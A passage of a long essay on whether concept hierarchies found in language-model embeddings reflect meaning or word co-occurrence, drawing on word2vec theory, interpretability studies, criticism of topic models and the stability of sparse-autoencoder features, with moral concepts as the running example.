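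Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec in effect fits vectors so that the dot product for each word pair matches the pair's PMI minus a constant. In 2025, Dhruva Karkada and others derived a version for M, in which training fits vectors w so that w(i) · w(j) is as close as possible to M(i, j) for every pair.

The best solution uses the eigenvectors of the matrix. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one per word, and multiplying it by the matrix scales every number by the same factor, the eigenvalue. A word's first coordinate is its entry in the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, times the square root of that eigenvalue. Its second coordinate comes from the eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue, and so on. A 300-dimensional embedding keeps only the top 300 eigenvectors, so it is a compressed copy of the co-occurrence table. The words' meanings can affect the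 embedding only through the counts.

### Four words and two explanations

A very small case shows how a tree comes out of such a table. Suppose the values of M for four moral words are these:

| | kindness | compassion | loyalty | patriotism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kindness | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| compassion | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| loyalty | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| patriotism | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

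The first eigenvector is (1, 1, 1, 1). Multiplying it by any row gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.9, so its eigenvalue is 1.9. It reflects only that all four words co-occur more than chance predicts. The second, (1, 1, −1, −1), splits the words into their two pairs. The "kindness" row gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1, so its eigenvalue is 1.1. The last two, (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), each have an eigenvalue of 0.5 and separate the words within a pair. In decreasing order of eigenvalue, the eigenvectors describe a tree from the top down.

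Compression also exaggerates the groups. With all four coordinates, "kindness" and "compassion" have a cosine of 0.5, as in the table. With only the first two, both words are at (0.69, 0.52), so their cosine rises to 1. "Loyalty" and "patriotism" are both at (0.69, −0.52). The cosine between words from different pairs rises only from 0.2 to 0.27.

"Kindness" and "compassion" can appear together more often than chance even if writers don't treat them as related ideas. Suppose a quarter of the corpus is obituaries, a quarter is campaign speeches, and half is other text. "Kindness" and "compassion" each appear at 7/3 of their average rate in obituaries, at their average rate in speeches, and at a third of it elsewhere. "Loyalty" and "patriotism" follow the same pattern with obituaries and speeches swapped. Within each kind of text, writers use these words independently of one another, so an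 obituary that mentions kindness is no more likely than other obituaries to mention compassion.

To find R for two words, multiply their relative rates in each kind of text and average the products, weighting by the size of each part:

- Within a pair: ¼ × (7/3 × 7/3) + ¼ × (1 × 1) + ½ × (1/3 × 1/3) = 5/3, which gives M = 0.5.
- Across the pairs: ¼ × (7/3 × 1) + ¼ × (1 × 7/3) + ½ × (1/3 × 1/3) = 11/9, which gives M = 0.2.

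These are exactly the values in the table. (The 1s on the diagonal also assume that writers tend to repeat a word they have just used. Changing that value would shift all four eigenvalues by the same amount and would not change the eigenvectors.) The matrix is identical, so the embedding and the tree are too. More text of the same kinds would not help, because it would only make the estimates of the same ratios more precise.

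This is a plausible way to produce a co-occurrence matrix. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) uses the same derivation with the time of year in place of genre. In its model, "ski" and "December" co-occur because both are more common in winter text, even though they appear independently of each other within a given season.

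### Why broad branches separate first

Nava and Wyart show that the four-word pattern holds for much larger trees. They take their taxonomy from WordNet, a hand-built database of English that files each noun under more general ones, such as "owl" under "bird" and "bird" under "animal". The distance between two nouns is the number of links on the path between them. The theory assumes that M depends only on this distance, apart from random variation, and that M is positive and falls as the distance grows.

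The proof uses an idealised tree in which every node above the bottom level has two branches. Swapping the two branches below a node changes none of the distances, so it leaves the matrix unchanged. The matrix therefore has two types of eigenvector. One type gives all words on the same level the same value. Each eigenvector of the other type belongs to a single node, and the main one for a node is positive on one branch below it, negative on the other, and zero elsewhere in the tree.

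The largest eigenvalue belongs to an eigenvector of the first type with only positive values, like (1, 1, 1, 1) above. The eigenvalues for each fork come from a small symmetric table of numbers, and the table for a low fork is one corner of the table for a higher fork. Adding rows and columns to such a table can't lower its largest eigenvalue, so the largest eigenvalue for a higher fork is at least as large as the one for a lower fork. In a taxonomy of organisms, plants therefore separate from animals before birds separate from fish.

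Forks at the same height have equal eigenvalues, so any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector. In the organism tree, the third axis may partly separate birds from fish and partly flowers from trees. A researcher naming such an axis among moral words might invent a single concept to explain two unrelated distinctions.

On average, the theory passes its first test. Nava and Wyart counted how often nouns co-occur in English Wikipedia within a window of 16 words, giving more weight to pairs that appear closer together in the text. They then sampled 5,000 pairs of nouns at each distance from 0 to 6 links in the hierarchy. The average M fell roughly exponentially with distance, along the curve 1.967 × e^(−1.235d). By that curve, a noun and its immediate parent co-occur about 1.8 times as often as chance predicts, two nouns with the same parent about 1.2 times as often, and nouns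 four links apart barely more often than chance.

They then looked for the predicted order of splits in two sets of vectors for 11,735 unambiguous nouns. The first set was word2vec-style embeddings, which they computed directly from the Wikipedia counts. The second was the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. These are the vectors the model compares with its final activation to score each candidate for the next word. They drew trees of 15 nouns from WordNet, up to 5,000 trees for each starting noun, and measured how closely the space spanned by the data's leading eigenvectors matched the space spanned by the predicted ones.

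Both sets matched the theory much better than vectors with shuffled labels. They also beat a stricter control that kept the 15 vectors of a tree and shuffled only their positions within it. Only 21 starting nouns had enough descendants for 15-noun trees. For seven-noun trees, 144 did, and most of those still beat the stricter control. Two-billion-parameter models and simple counts share this structure, which is fairly strong evidence that a language model does not need special machinery for hierarchies to produce it.

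The match was much weaker for middle-layer activations in Gemma and a small Llama model, although it still beat the controls. Nava and Wyart gave the models one word at a time, such as "Animal", and did not search for the best layer, so their results may understate what the activations contain. Still, many studies of moral concepts use activations for whole sentences, and the theory predicts much less about those than about vectors for single words.

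*Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a similar order during training, with broad categories appearing before fine ones. In a model trained on simple children's stories, the earliest distinctions were partly grammatical, and combining the first two dimensions picked out verbs. The top split in a list of moral words could likewise separate verbs such as "betray" and "obey" from nouns such as "treason" and "obedience", which is a broad distinction but not a moral one.

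### The functional account

A rival explanation starts from how a concept's vector should affect a model's output. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) require that adding the vector for "animal" to a model's final activation makes animal words more likely without favouring one kind of animal over another. If the vector also raised the odds of "owl" relative to "dog", it would represent a blend of "animal" and "bird".

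A model's score for a candidate word is the dot product of the activation and the word's unembedding. Adding the animal vector therefore changes the odds of "owl" against "dog" by a factor that depends on the dot product of that vector and the difference between their unembeddings. These odds must stay the same, so that dot product must be zero. All animal words must then have the same dot product with the animal vector, and differences between kinds of animal must be perpendicular to it. A child concept's vector is therefore its parent's vector plus a perpendicular refinement.

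In a moral version, adding a "virtue" vector would make the model more likely to name a virtue but no more likely to choose kindness over loyalty. That would require "kindness" and "thrift" to be virtues to exactly the same degree, which fits badly with psychologists' finding that membership in human categories is a matter of degree. Park and colleagues expect only approximate equality in trained models, with values clustered closely around the ideal.

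"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" tested the account on Gemma 2B, with similar results for Llama 3. The test used 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in the model's vocabulary. Each concept's vector was estimated from some of its words and tested on the rest. As predicted, the held-out words scored near 1 on average, and random words near 0. The pattern disappeared when the unembeddings were shuffled. The vectors of child concepts were also at right angles to those of their parents, as predicted.

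The right angles are weak evidence for this account. Nava and Wyart applied the same test to artificial embeddings built only from the fitted distance curve, with no language model involved. The difference between child and parent was again nearly perpendicular to the parent. The artificial embeddings also separated held-out words from random ones, though with more scatter than Gemma's. Both results would therefore be expected in Gemma even if its unembeddings merely reflected co-occurrence.

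*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles can appear without meaningful data. Even untrained unembeddings showed the same geometry after whitening, a transformation that evens out the spread of the vectors in all directions. A small example suggests why. Suppose four animal words have vectors at right angles to each other, (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and the first two words are birds. If each concept's vector is the average of its words, "animal" is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and "bird" is (½, ½, 0, 0). The difference between them is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), and its dot product with "animal" is zero. The right angle appears because the bird words are also animal words, whatever the vectors contain. With a randomly chosen parent that shares no words with "bird", the dot product is no longer zero, so a control that shuffles the parents does not rule out this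 explanation.

Evidence from mathematics fits this explanation. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, built vectors for mathematical structures, such as groups and rings, from separate collections of texts about each one. The texts about a child concept were no longer a subset of the texts about its parent, and the right angles did not appear. Their absence could have other causes, such as the fact that many of these concepts have names several tokens long. The success with held-out words is harder to dismiss, because random vectors would fail that test. But it shows that the words under a concept have something in common, which both accounts predict.

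### Lattices and the direction of "is a"

A concept can have several parents in a concept lattice, but only one in a tree. Each concept in the lattice consists of a set of objects and the attributes they all share, and it falls under another concept when its objects are a subset of the other's. For example, "eagle" can fall under both "bird" and "predator", and "filial piety" under both "duty to family" and "deference".

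In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, Xiong (2026) looked for such a structure in three open language models. Xiong took five areas of WordNet and used another model, GPT-4o, to list attributes for each area and label which objects have them. The animal area had 7,342 objects and 100 attributes, such as "lays eggs". Xiong then trained a classifier on those labels to find a direction and a cut-off for each attribute. To judge whether one concept falls under another, Xiong checked whether the first scores highly on the attributes prominent in the second. Unlike cosine similarity, this comparison can give a different result when the two concepts are swapped.

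The method recovered many of WordNet's "is a" links. Xiong reports F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted links that are correct with the share of true links found. Llama 3.1 8B scored 77% for animals, 68% for events and 70% for cognition, while random directions scored about 50%. Larger models improved most on events and cognition, the two abstract areas. None of the areas covered moral concepts, but the abstract results are probably the better guide to how the method would do on them.

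This finding does not amount to discovering a lattice inside the models, for two reasons. Xiong proves that thresholded attributes always form a lattice, but that is a standard result for any yes-or-no table of objects and attributes, even a random one. Only the match with WordNet is therefore evidence. The attributes also came with labels, so the structure was not found without supervision. For moral concepts, GPT-4o would have to label whether, say, obedience "protects the vulnerable", and its moral judgments would become part of the benchmark.

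Plain co-occurrence counts fail most clearly on direction, meaning which of two concepts includes the other, because co-occurrence, like cosine, is symmetric. Gangloff tested this in mathematics, where definitions settle the answer. Vectors that averaged a model's activations over texts about each structure reflected how close two structures were, but not which included the other. Statistics of the words in the same texts captured closeness at least as well. Once Gangloff removed what those statistics explained, the vectors contained no further information about closeness.

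However, a probe on the model's activations could detect whether an object was an instance of a structure, but the same probe failed on the word statistics. The model therefore represents some information about the "is a" relation that word counts lack, although the usual averaged vectors don't capture it. If moral concepts behave the same way, clustering averaged vectors would recover mostly what word counts contain, and researchers would need other methods to find a concept hierarchy.

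### Beyond counts of single pairs

Three findings complicate the idea that two words have similar vectors because they often appear together, but only one is clear evidence of something beyond word statistics.

The months form a circle in many embeddings. Karkada and colleagues show that a circle follows when the co-occurrence of two months depends only on the interval between them. Co-occurrence counts can therefore produce a circle as readily as a tree, which matters when interpreting an embedding that reproduces the value circle. The researchers then deleted every co-occurrence count between two different months from a Wikipedia matrix of 25,000 words. In embeddings of 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order (leaving out the ambiguous "May").

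Other words had supplied the missing information. "Ski", "beach" and "hurricane" also depend on the season, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to rebuild the circle of months, while number words were not. The circle therefore still comes from co-occurrence, but with other words rather than between the months themselves. "Kindness" and "compassion" could likewise have similar embeddings without ever sharing a sentence, so deleting the sentences that contain both would be a poor test of where their similarity comes from. The result also makes the genre problem worse. If thousands of words vary with genre, a cluster that genre produces will survive the loss of a few counts, as the circle did, so its stability would not be evidence of a conceptual origin.

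Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, start from a different puzzle. Long passages are almost always unique, so each appears in training with only one next word. This is hard to square with one standard explanation of why a language model gives two passages similar vectors, which is that the same words can follow both. They trained models on three artificial languages in which each input likewise appears with only one next word. In the simplest, an input might consist of an identification number, "dark red" and "small circle", and the correct answer was the single label "red circle". Nothing in the labels indicated that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

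Early in training, the models nevertheless grouped inputs by shared colour and shape, in some cases almost perfectly. With enough training and capacity, these groups later faded, and inputs with different labels became closer to equally far apart. Meaningful groups can therefore form without similar next words. Word-level statistics could still have contributed, because "dark red" and "light red" both appeared with the label "red circle". The models also saw the same 800 examples thousands of times, unlike in ordinary language model training. For moral concepts, the hierarchy that clustering finds may depend on when training stopped.

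The strongest case against simple co-occurrence counting comes from research on grounding, the link between a word and what it refers to. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small models on transcripts of conversations with children. They gave each word two unrelated codes, one for descriptions of the scene and one for speech, so the models had to learn that the "book" in the scene and the "book" in the conversation belong together. For 100 common nouns, they measured how much easier the spoken word became to predict when the matching object was in the scene.

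At first, nouns whose two codes often occurred in the same stretch of training text benefited most. The benefit then kept growing, but became less closely related to co-occurrence. This happened in transformers, the design behind most current language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2, but not in an older one, the LSTM. Wu and colleagues also found the parts of the transformer that carried information from the scene to the spoken word. Switching them off raised the correct word's surprisal, which is higher when the model gives the word a lower probability, from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen parts left it at 4.76.

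This is good evidence that a model can learn to use context in a way that a table of pair counts does not capture. It is less clear how far the finding applies to embeddings. Wu and colleagues measured co-occurrence crudely, by whether both codes appeared anywhere in the same 512 tokens, and a finer count might have explained more. The nouns also named objects, such as books and boxes. Moral words like "fairness" don't name objects in a scene, so they may depend more heavily on text statistics.

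### From origin to artifact

Structure that comes from word co-occurrence can correspond to a real relation between concepts. Nava and Wyart's counts separate plants from animals, which really do differ, and Karkada and colleagues' counts put the months in a circle, which matches the yearly cycle. In both cases, the counts reflect real relations because people tend to write about related things together. A moral tree is therefore not necessarily an artifact just because it comes from co-occurrence.

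The same reply can be made about moral concepts. If people think of kindness and compassion as closely related, they will often mention them together, and an embedding built from those mentions will partly reflect what people think. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) offers some support. It compared people's ratings of words on 28 scales with the words' positions along matching directions in language model embeddings. Scales that were related in the ratings tended to be related in the embeddings. Whitening the embeddings, as Park and colleagues do, weakened the match with people's ratings by about 20%, which suggests that the overlap between directions is part of the meaning and not noise.

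But the reply shows only that co-occurrence can track conceptual relations. For plants and months, researchers could check the result against biology and the calendar. Moral concepts have no agreed hierarchy to check against. The example of obituaries and campaign speeches also shows that a perfectly clean split can arise without any link between the ideas. Topic models, which also group words by where they occur, face the same problem.

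Researchers could test the genre explanation by computing M separately within each kind of text. In the four-word example, "kindness" and "compassion" would co-occur only as often as chance predicts within obituaries, because writers there use them independently. If the two words still co-occurred more often than chance predicts within obituaries, speeches and every other genre, genre alone could not explain the pair. Narrower genres within obituaries, or stock phrases, could still keep two words together without a conceptual relation. Controlling for genre could also hide a real relation, since writers may use both words in obituaries because both describe how someone treated others. Even so, a cluster that survived the test would be better evidence of a conceptual relation than an untested one.

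A researcher who finds a moral tree in a language model's embeddings should also run the same clustering on plain word counts from similar text, to see how much of the tree the counts explain. If both give the same tree, it may still reflect how people relate the concepts, but it is not evidence that the model has organised them in some deeper way. The model could still use a tree that comes from word counts, but only interventions can settle whether it does. Nava and Wyart accept that such an arrangement may be useful to a model even if it did not arise because it was useful.

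The evidence for the first step also has a gap, because Nava and Wyart did not check separately whether moral nouns that are closer in WordNet co-occur more. Their distance curve pools nouns of all kinds, and they show detailed results for only two starting points, "organism" and "cognition". Success with "cognition" suggests that the pattern extends to some abstract nouns, but moral nouns could well be different. Writers often mention a virtue together with its opposite, as in "loyalty and betrayal", which could make distant concepts co-occur more than close ones.

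The researchers' word list also leaves out much of the moral vocabulary. They used only nouns, which excludes "cruel" and "obey", and dropped nouns without a clear single sense. Where WordNet gives a noun several parents, they kept only one, so the test could not detect overlapping categories. Extending the test to moral nouns would not take much computing, since counting the words in Wikipedia took about 48 hours on an ordinary Apple processor. It would be harder to agree on a taxonomy of moral nouns from which to measure the distances.

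## What critics of topic models found, and how it applies to sparse autoencoders

In the early 2010s, many humanities scholars began using topic models, which sort the words in a large collection of texts into groups called topics. Critics soon showed that a topic can look like a concept while mixing unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders, now a common tool for finding concepts inside language models, are mathematically similar to topic models, and several of the same criticisms apply to them.

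### How a topic model works

The most widely used topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei and colleagues published in 2003. LDA treats a document as a mixture of topics, say 70% religion and 30% law, and a topic as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. It makes the artificial assumption that each word in a document was produced by picking a topic at random in those proportions and then picking a word at random using that topic's probabilities. If "mercy" has a probability of 0.01 in the religious topic and 0.002 in the legal one, the chance that any given word in this document is "mercy" is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.002 = 0.0076.

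Fitting the model means finding the topics and mixtures that would best explain a set of real documents. The algorithm typically starts by assigning words to topics at random, then revises the assignments until words that appear in the same documents tend to be assigned to the same topics. It ignores word order and has no information about what any word means. The researcher chooses the number of topics and later labels them "religion" or "law", usually after reading the ten or so most probable words in each.

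Those lists can be very persuasive. *Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2009) gives an example from New York Times articles: "play, film, movie, theater, production, star, director, stage". *Words Alone* (Schmidt, 2013) explains why historians and literary scholars wanted to read such topics as concepts. A single word represents an idea poorly because it may be ambiguous, go out of use or be too rare to count reliably. A topic pools many words, and it can separate the two senses of "bank". But reading a topic as a concept assumes that its words have something in common (Schmidt calls this coherence) and that it means the same thing in every document (stability).

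### Pacific whaling and Atlantic shipping

To test whether topics are coherent, Schmidt used data in which mistakes are easy to see. He took digitised logbooks of nineteenth-century American ships and treated each voyage as a text and each day's position, to a tenth of a degree, as a word. A ship that spent two days docked in Boston produced a text with the same word twice. The data had about 600,000 "words" in 11,000 "texts", with a few very common positions and many rare ones, much as in ordinary language. Each topic was a set of places that tended to occur on the same voyages, so he could draw a whole topic on a map.

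The model worked well with 25 topics, several of which each matched a known whaling ground. With nine topics, one combined Pacific whaling out of Hawaii with the unrelated merchant route between the American east coast and England. Seven of its ten most frequent positions were on the Atlantic route, and none were in the whaling grounds. Someone who saw only those ten would have called the topic "transatlantic shipping" and missed the Pacific half. The top-ten lists were misleading for other topics too, including one that appeared to cover the Gulf of Mexico but stretched from New York to Rio de Janeiro.

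Nine topics were probably too few, so unrelated routes had to share one. Schmidt calls this an extreme test because he used nearly default settings on data the software was not designed for, and he expects topic models to do better on language. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often topics go wrong in ordinary text. It does show that a list of top words can hide a serious error, and words, unlike routes, can't be plotted on a map to reveal it.

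He also points out that a scholar could easily explain the error away. Anyone told that whaling and Atlantic trade belong together could find a reason, particularly because a small third cluster near Cape Verde probably did involve whaling. This is even easier with moral topics. If a topic merged hospital ethics with charity fundraising, for example, "care" would seem a good name for it.

Schmidt's second test was whether topics are stable over time. He fitted 125 topics to about 3,500 articles from *PMLA*, the journal of the Modern Language Association, then divided the words assigned to each topic into an earlier and a later half. One topic's top words were "grant state twain language foreign bs teachers", which looks like a topic about education in nineteenth-century America. Before 1959 it was mostly about universities and degrees, and "bs" and "ba" ranked third and fourth. After 1959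 those words fell to 115th and 570th, and the topic was mostly about Mark Twain. The software had converted the text to lower case, so "grant" could come from land-grant colleges or from Ulysses Grant, whose autobiography Twain helped to publish.

Schmidt chose this topic because it was one of the worst of about 70 in English. Twelve topics chosen at random looked better but still changed somewhat over time. An Italian topic, for instance, was weighted towards the British Museum before 1924 and towards Dante and Petrarch afterwards. A topic headed "honour, duty, courage" in two centuries of newspapers could likewise shift from duelling to military service, while a chart of its frequency would look like the history of one idea.

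### Judging and labelling topics

Chang and colleagues had already devised word intrusion, a test of coherence that relies on human judges. People see a topic's five most probable words along with an intruder, a word that is improbable in that topic but common in another, and have to pick out the intruder. With "dog, cat, horse, apple, pig, cow", most people pick "apple". When a topic's words have no common theme, people can only guess. Chang's team fitted three kinds of topic model, with 50, 100 and 150 topics each, to 8,447 New York Times articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, and paid eight online workers to judge each set of words.

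Some topics passed easily, such as "artist, exhibition, gallery, museum, painting". Another contained "committee, legislation, proposal, republican" and "taxis", and seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the word that didn't belong, although it was one of the topic's own words. The correlated topic model, which allows for topics that tend to occur together, usually predicted the words of new documents best but did worst with the human judges. Models that predicted better tended to have less interpretable topics, so a good statistical fit is not evidence that the groups are concepts.

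Passing the word intrusion test is not strong evidence either. The test covers only a topic's top five words, and so many of the top positions in Schmidt's mixed topic lay on a single route that it might well have passed. Passing also doesn't show whether the words reflect a concept or a genre. People would spot an intruder added to "kindness, compassion, devoted, generous, gentle" whether those words form a group because of how people relate the ideas or only because of how they write obituaries.

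Even a coherent topic can get the wrong label. Gillings and Hardie (2022), in *The interpretation of topic models for scholarly analysis*, labelled the topics from two models of the same corpus both by glancing at the top words and by closely reading a sample of the texts. They found that glancing at the top words produced incomplete or incorrect labels, and that these depended considerably on the analysts' specialist knowledge. One of the models excluded very common words such as "the", as most studies do, which drastically changed the outcome.

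Shadrova, in *Topic models do not model topics* (2021), reports that the two ways of labelling agreed on only one topic in twenty, which was about wind farms in Scotland. A topic that looked like "community" from its top words was about terrorism. Other pairs of labels were much closer, such as "wildlife" and "endangered or extinct wildlife", so the figure exaggerates how often the top words were badly misleading. Still, a topic labelled "loyalty" could be about supermarket reward cards rather than the moral concept.

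Shadrova's own objection, more basic than bad labels, is that an algorithm cannot extract themes from a text's words because the themes are not in the words. Her example is "The King died and then the Queen died". A linguist may say the topic is first the king and then the queen, a social scientist may say it is death or royalty, and a literary scholar may say it is grief, a word that does not occur in the sentence. Scholars construct such categories for a purpose. No theory in linguistics implies that word groups with more distinct statistics are more distinct themes.

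She also warns of apophenia, the tendency to see meaningful patterns in random material, and of confirmation bias. Both are especially dangerous when researchers adjust the number of topics until the results look sensible. Statistical checks cannot remove this danger, because they test how well the model fits the word counts. Conceptual validation, as she calls it, would need human ratings, comparison with other methods, and some evidence that distinctive co-occurrence of words reflects themes at all.

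Her evidence that nobody can validate a topic model against its rivals is more mixed. She cites a worrying result from a study of more than 3,000 German constitutional court decisions, in which adding ten texts changed the topics massively. She also estimates that five choices for the number of topics and 10,000 starting words could yield 50,000 models from one corpus, far more than anyone could compare. This is weaker evidence, because many of those models might be nearly the same.

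Goldstone and Underwood compared some models directly in *What Can Topic Models of PMLA Teach Us* (2012). Rerunning the algorithm with the same number of topics usually made little difference. Changing the number could make the results look substantially different, but they compared this to cutting the same picture into a jigsaw of 100 pieces or 150, where the picture stays the same even though no two pieces match.

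They accept that a topic is only a pattern of co-occurring words, and they defend topics as a way to explore a collection. One of their topics consisted of basic Italian words such as "che" and "gli". These words don't form a theme, but the topic shows that *PMLA* has quoted less and less Italian since the middle of the twentieth century. Another topic, headed "structure, pattern, form, unity", began to rise in the 1940s, a decade or more before literary scholars are supposed to have taken up structuralism, and the articles that used it most were not structuralist. This is a good reason to look again at the usual history, though, as they say, it does not overturn it.

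The jigsaw comparison is less helpful to someone looking for a hierarchy. The "structure" topic came from a model with 150 topics. A model with 100 had no such topic, and some of the words from "structure" appeared in a topic headed "time, experience, reality, work, sense", which connects literary form to reflection on human life. Goldstone and Underwood consider neither version wrong. But a hierarchy specifies where the divisions fall and which larger group each part belongs to, and both changed between the models. If "loyalty" were grouped with "duty" in one model and with "friendship" in another, both models might be useful for browsing, but neither would settle where loyalty belongs.

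### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder takes an activation vector of, say, 768 numbers and computes a strength for each of several thousand features, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder stores one direction per feature. To rebuild the original vector, it multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results. Training minimises

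loss = |h − ĥ|² + α × (sum of the strengths)

where h is the original vector, ĥ the rebuilt one, and α a number that the researcher sets. The left-hand part rewards accurate rebuilding, and the right-hand part keeps most strengths at zero. A popular variant called TopK instead keeps a fixed number of the largest strengths, often 64, and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a sentence about a nurse who treats an enemy soldier activates a "care" feature with strength 2 and a "war" feature with strength 1. The rebuilt vector is then twice the care direction plus the war direction. As with topics, a person or another language model names each feature afterwards by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

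This looks much like a document that mixes two topics, and Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, show that the resemblance is mathematical. They begin by adapting the LDA recipe so that it produces an embedding of a document rather than its words:

1. Draw a mixture of topics for the document, as in LDA.
2. Draw the number of contributions, which corresponds to the number of words.
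3. For each contribution, pick a topic from the mixture, a direction close to that topic's main direction, and a strength.
4. Add up the contributions and some random noise.

They then simplify the recipe. The contributions become very many and very small, all those from one topic point in exactly the same direction, and each topic's total strength varies independently of the others once the mixture is fixed. The embedding becomes D = Wa + noise, where W holds the topic directions and a lists how much of each topic the document contains. With suitable settings for the probabilities, the most probable a for a given embedding is the one that minimises

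|D − Wa|² / 2σ² + β × (sum of the entries of a)

Here σ² is the variance of the noise, and β controls how strongly the recipe favours small amounts. Apart from constants, this is the sparse autoencoder's loss, with features in place of topics and strengths in place of amounts. A similar argument applies to TopK.

One simplification in the derivation is accurate only when a parameter that governs the total strength is large, but the last step sets that parameter to 1. The match is therefore exact for the simplified recipe but only approximate for the original one. The recipe also describes embeddings of whole documents, whereas researchers often train sparse autoencoders on a language model's activations at single words, where a "topic" could be anything that recurs from word to word, including capital letters.

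Girrbach and Akata conclude that features are better understood as themes that combine to explain an embedding than as separate mechanisms for steering a model. They also turned features into topics for five text collections, from film reviews to tweets, and had a language model judge the topics in a word-intrusion test. With 50 topics, the judge found the intruding word 54% of the time, compared with 45% for the best rival method and about 17% for guessing. With 500 topics, this fell to 40%, compared with 32% for the best rival, which was a different method from the best rival at 50 topics.

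These are good topics by the standards of topic modelling, but even in the best case the judge missed the intruder nearly half the time. The researchers clustered thousands of features into 50 topics using word embeddings such as word2vec. Building the upper level of a moral hierarchy this way would reintroduce word co-occurrence, whatever the features themselves had captured.

### Which objections still apply

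Schmidt's complaint about labels applies almost unchanged to sparse autoencoders. People who name features usually look at the inputs that activate them most, just as humanists looked at the top ten words, and may never see the weaker activations. A feature can also mix several concepts. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, found an image feature that covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables. The underlying vision model was trained on images paired with text, and the word "pool" fits all three. A feature for "just" actions might similarly activate on sentences in which "just" means "only", although context should make that less likely.

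With sparse autoencoders, the researcher still chooses the number of groups by setting the size of the feature dictionary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, cite earlier findings that features change with that size. They also provide probably the best evidence for Shadrova's worry about apophenia. They trained sparse autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text, and automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly. A random network does pass on some information about which word it received, so a feature that responds to one word may be easy to describe. A convincing description of a moral feature therefore does not prove that the model has learned a moral concept.

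Other objections apply much less to sparse autoencoders. LDA ignores word order, so it cannot tell "kind, not cruel" from "cruel, not kind". A language model's activations depend on order and context, and a sparse autoencoder can use this information. It also doesn't need to discard rare words. Shadrova notes that a popular topic-modelling package works with the 10,000 most frequent words, which leaves out about 83% of the vocabulary in the German court decisions.

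The criticism that topics are unstable over time applies partly to sparse autoencoders. Because context affects the activations, Mark Twain and land-grant colleges need not end up in one feature, but a feature may still change meaning across periods or genres. A researcher could use Schmidt's check here too, by collecting the passages that activate a "purity" feature, splitting them by date or type of text, and seeing whether both halves are about the same thing.

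A sparse autoencoder's feature is a direction in the activations of a working model, so researchers can also remove it and see whether the output changes. They can't do this with a topic, which describes a collection of texts. That is one reason to take sparse features for moral foundations more seriously than moral topics, though Girrbach and Akata's result suggests caution about how much a single feature will control.

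### Whether repeated training finds the same features

Like LDA, a sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers, so training it twice on the same data can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting numbers. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. Features also differed between runs in tests across three language models and two sets of training text. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to break up the activations but should not be taken as a complete list of what the model uses.

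Gerasimov and colleagues measured how often each feature reappeared across training runs. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2, and counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run contained a direction with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of the runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in 5% or fewer). This is much better than the 30% that Paulo and Belrose found, but their model was larger and their dictionary was eight times the size.

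Removing the stable features damaged the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. That ratio was chosen because unstable features are active less often. The unstable features also tended to respond to the surface form of the text. Automatic descriptions mentioned fragments of words for 39% of them, compared with 11% of the stable ones. More training made more features stable, but about 8% were still unstable after ten billion words and word pieces.

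However, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in different runs, even though the autoencoders divided it up differently each time, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov's team reproduced this with artificial data, in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane.

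Moral concepts could easily have this problem. If the directions for kindness, compassion, mercy and pity all lay close to one plane, one run might return "kindness" and "pity", and another "gentle treatment" and "sorrow for others". Both results would capture the region, but neither would show that it divides into those particular concepts. The next run might therefore not reproduce the lower branches of a hierarchy built on the first, even if the general area of care appeared every time.

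Stability also depends on the method. In the GPT-2 tests, fewer than 1% of features were unstable in the older design, which penalizes the sum of feature strengths, but it rebuilt the activations less accurately. In the random version of GPT-2, stable features largely disappeared, yet feature descriptions still scored well, so repeated runs can expose a failure that labelling misses. But every run used the same data in the same order, so repetition would not reveal a bias in the text. If obituaries in the data had caused "kindness" and "compassion" to share one feature, all 96 runs might have produced that feature.

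### Testing a hierarchy of features

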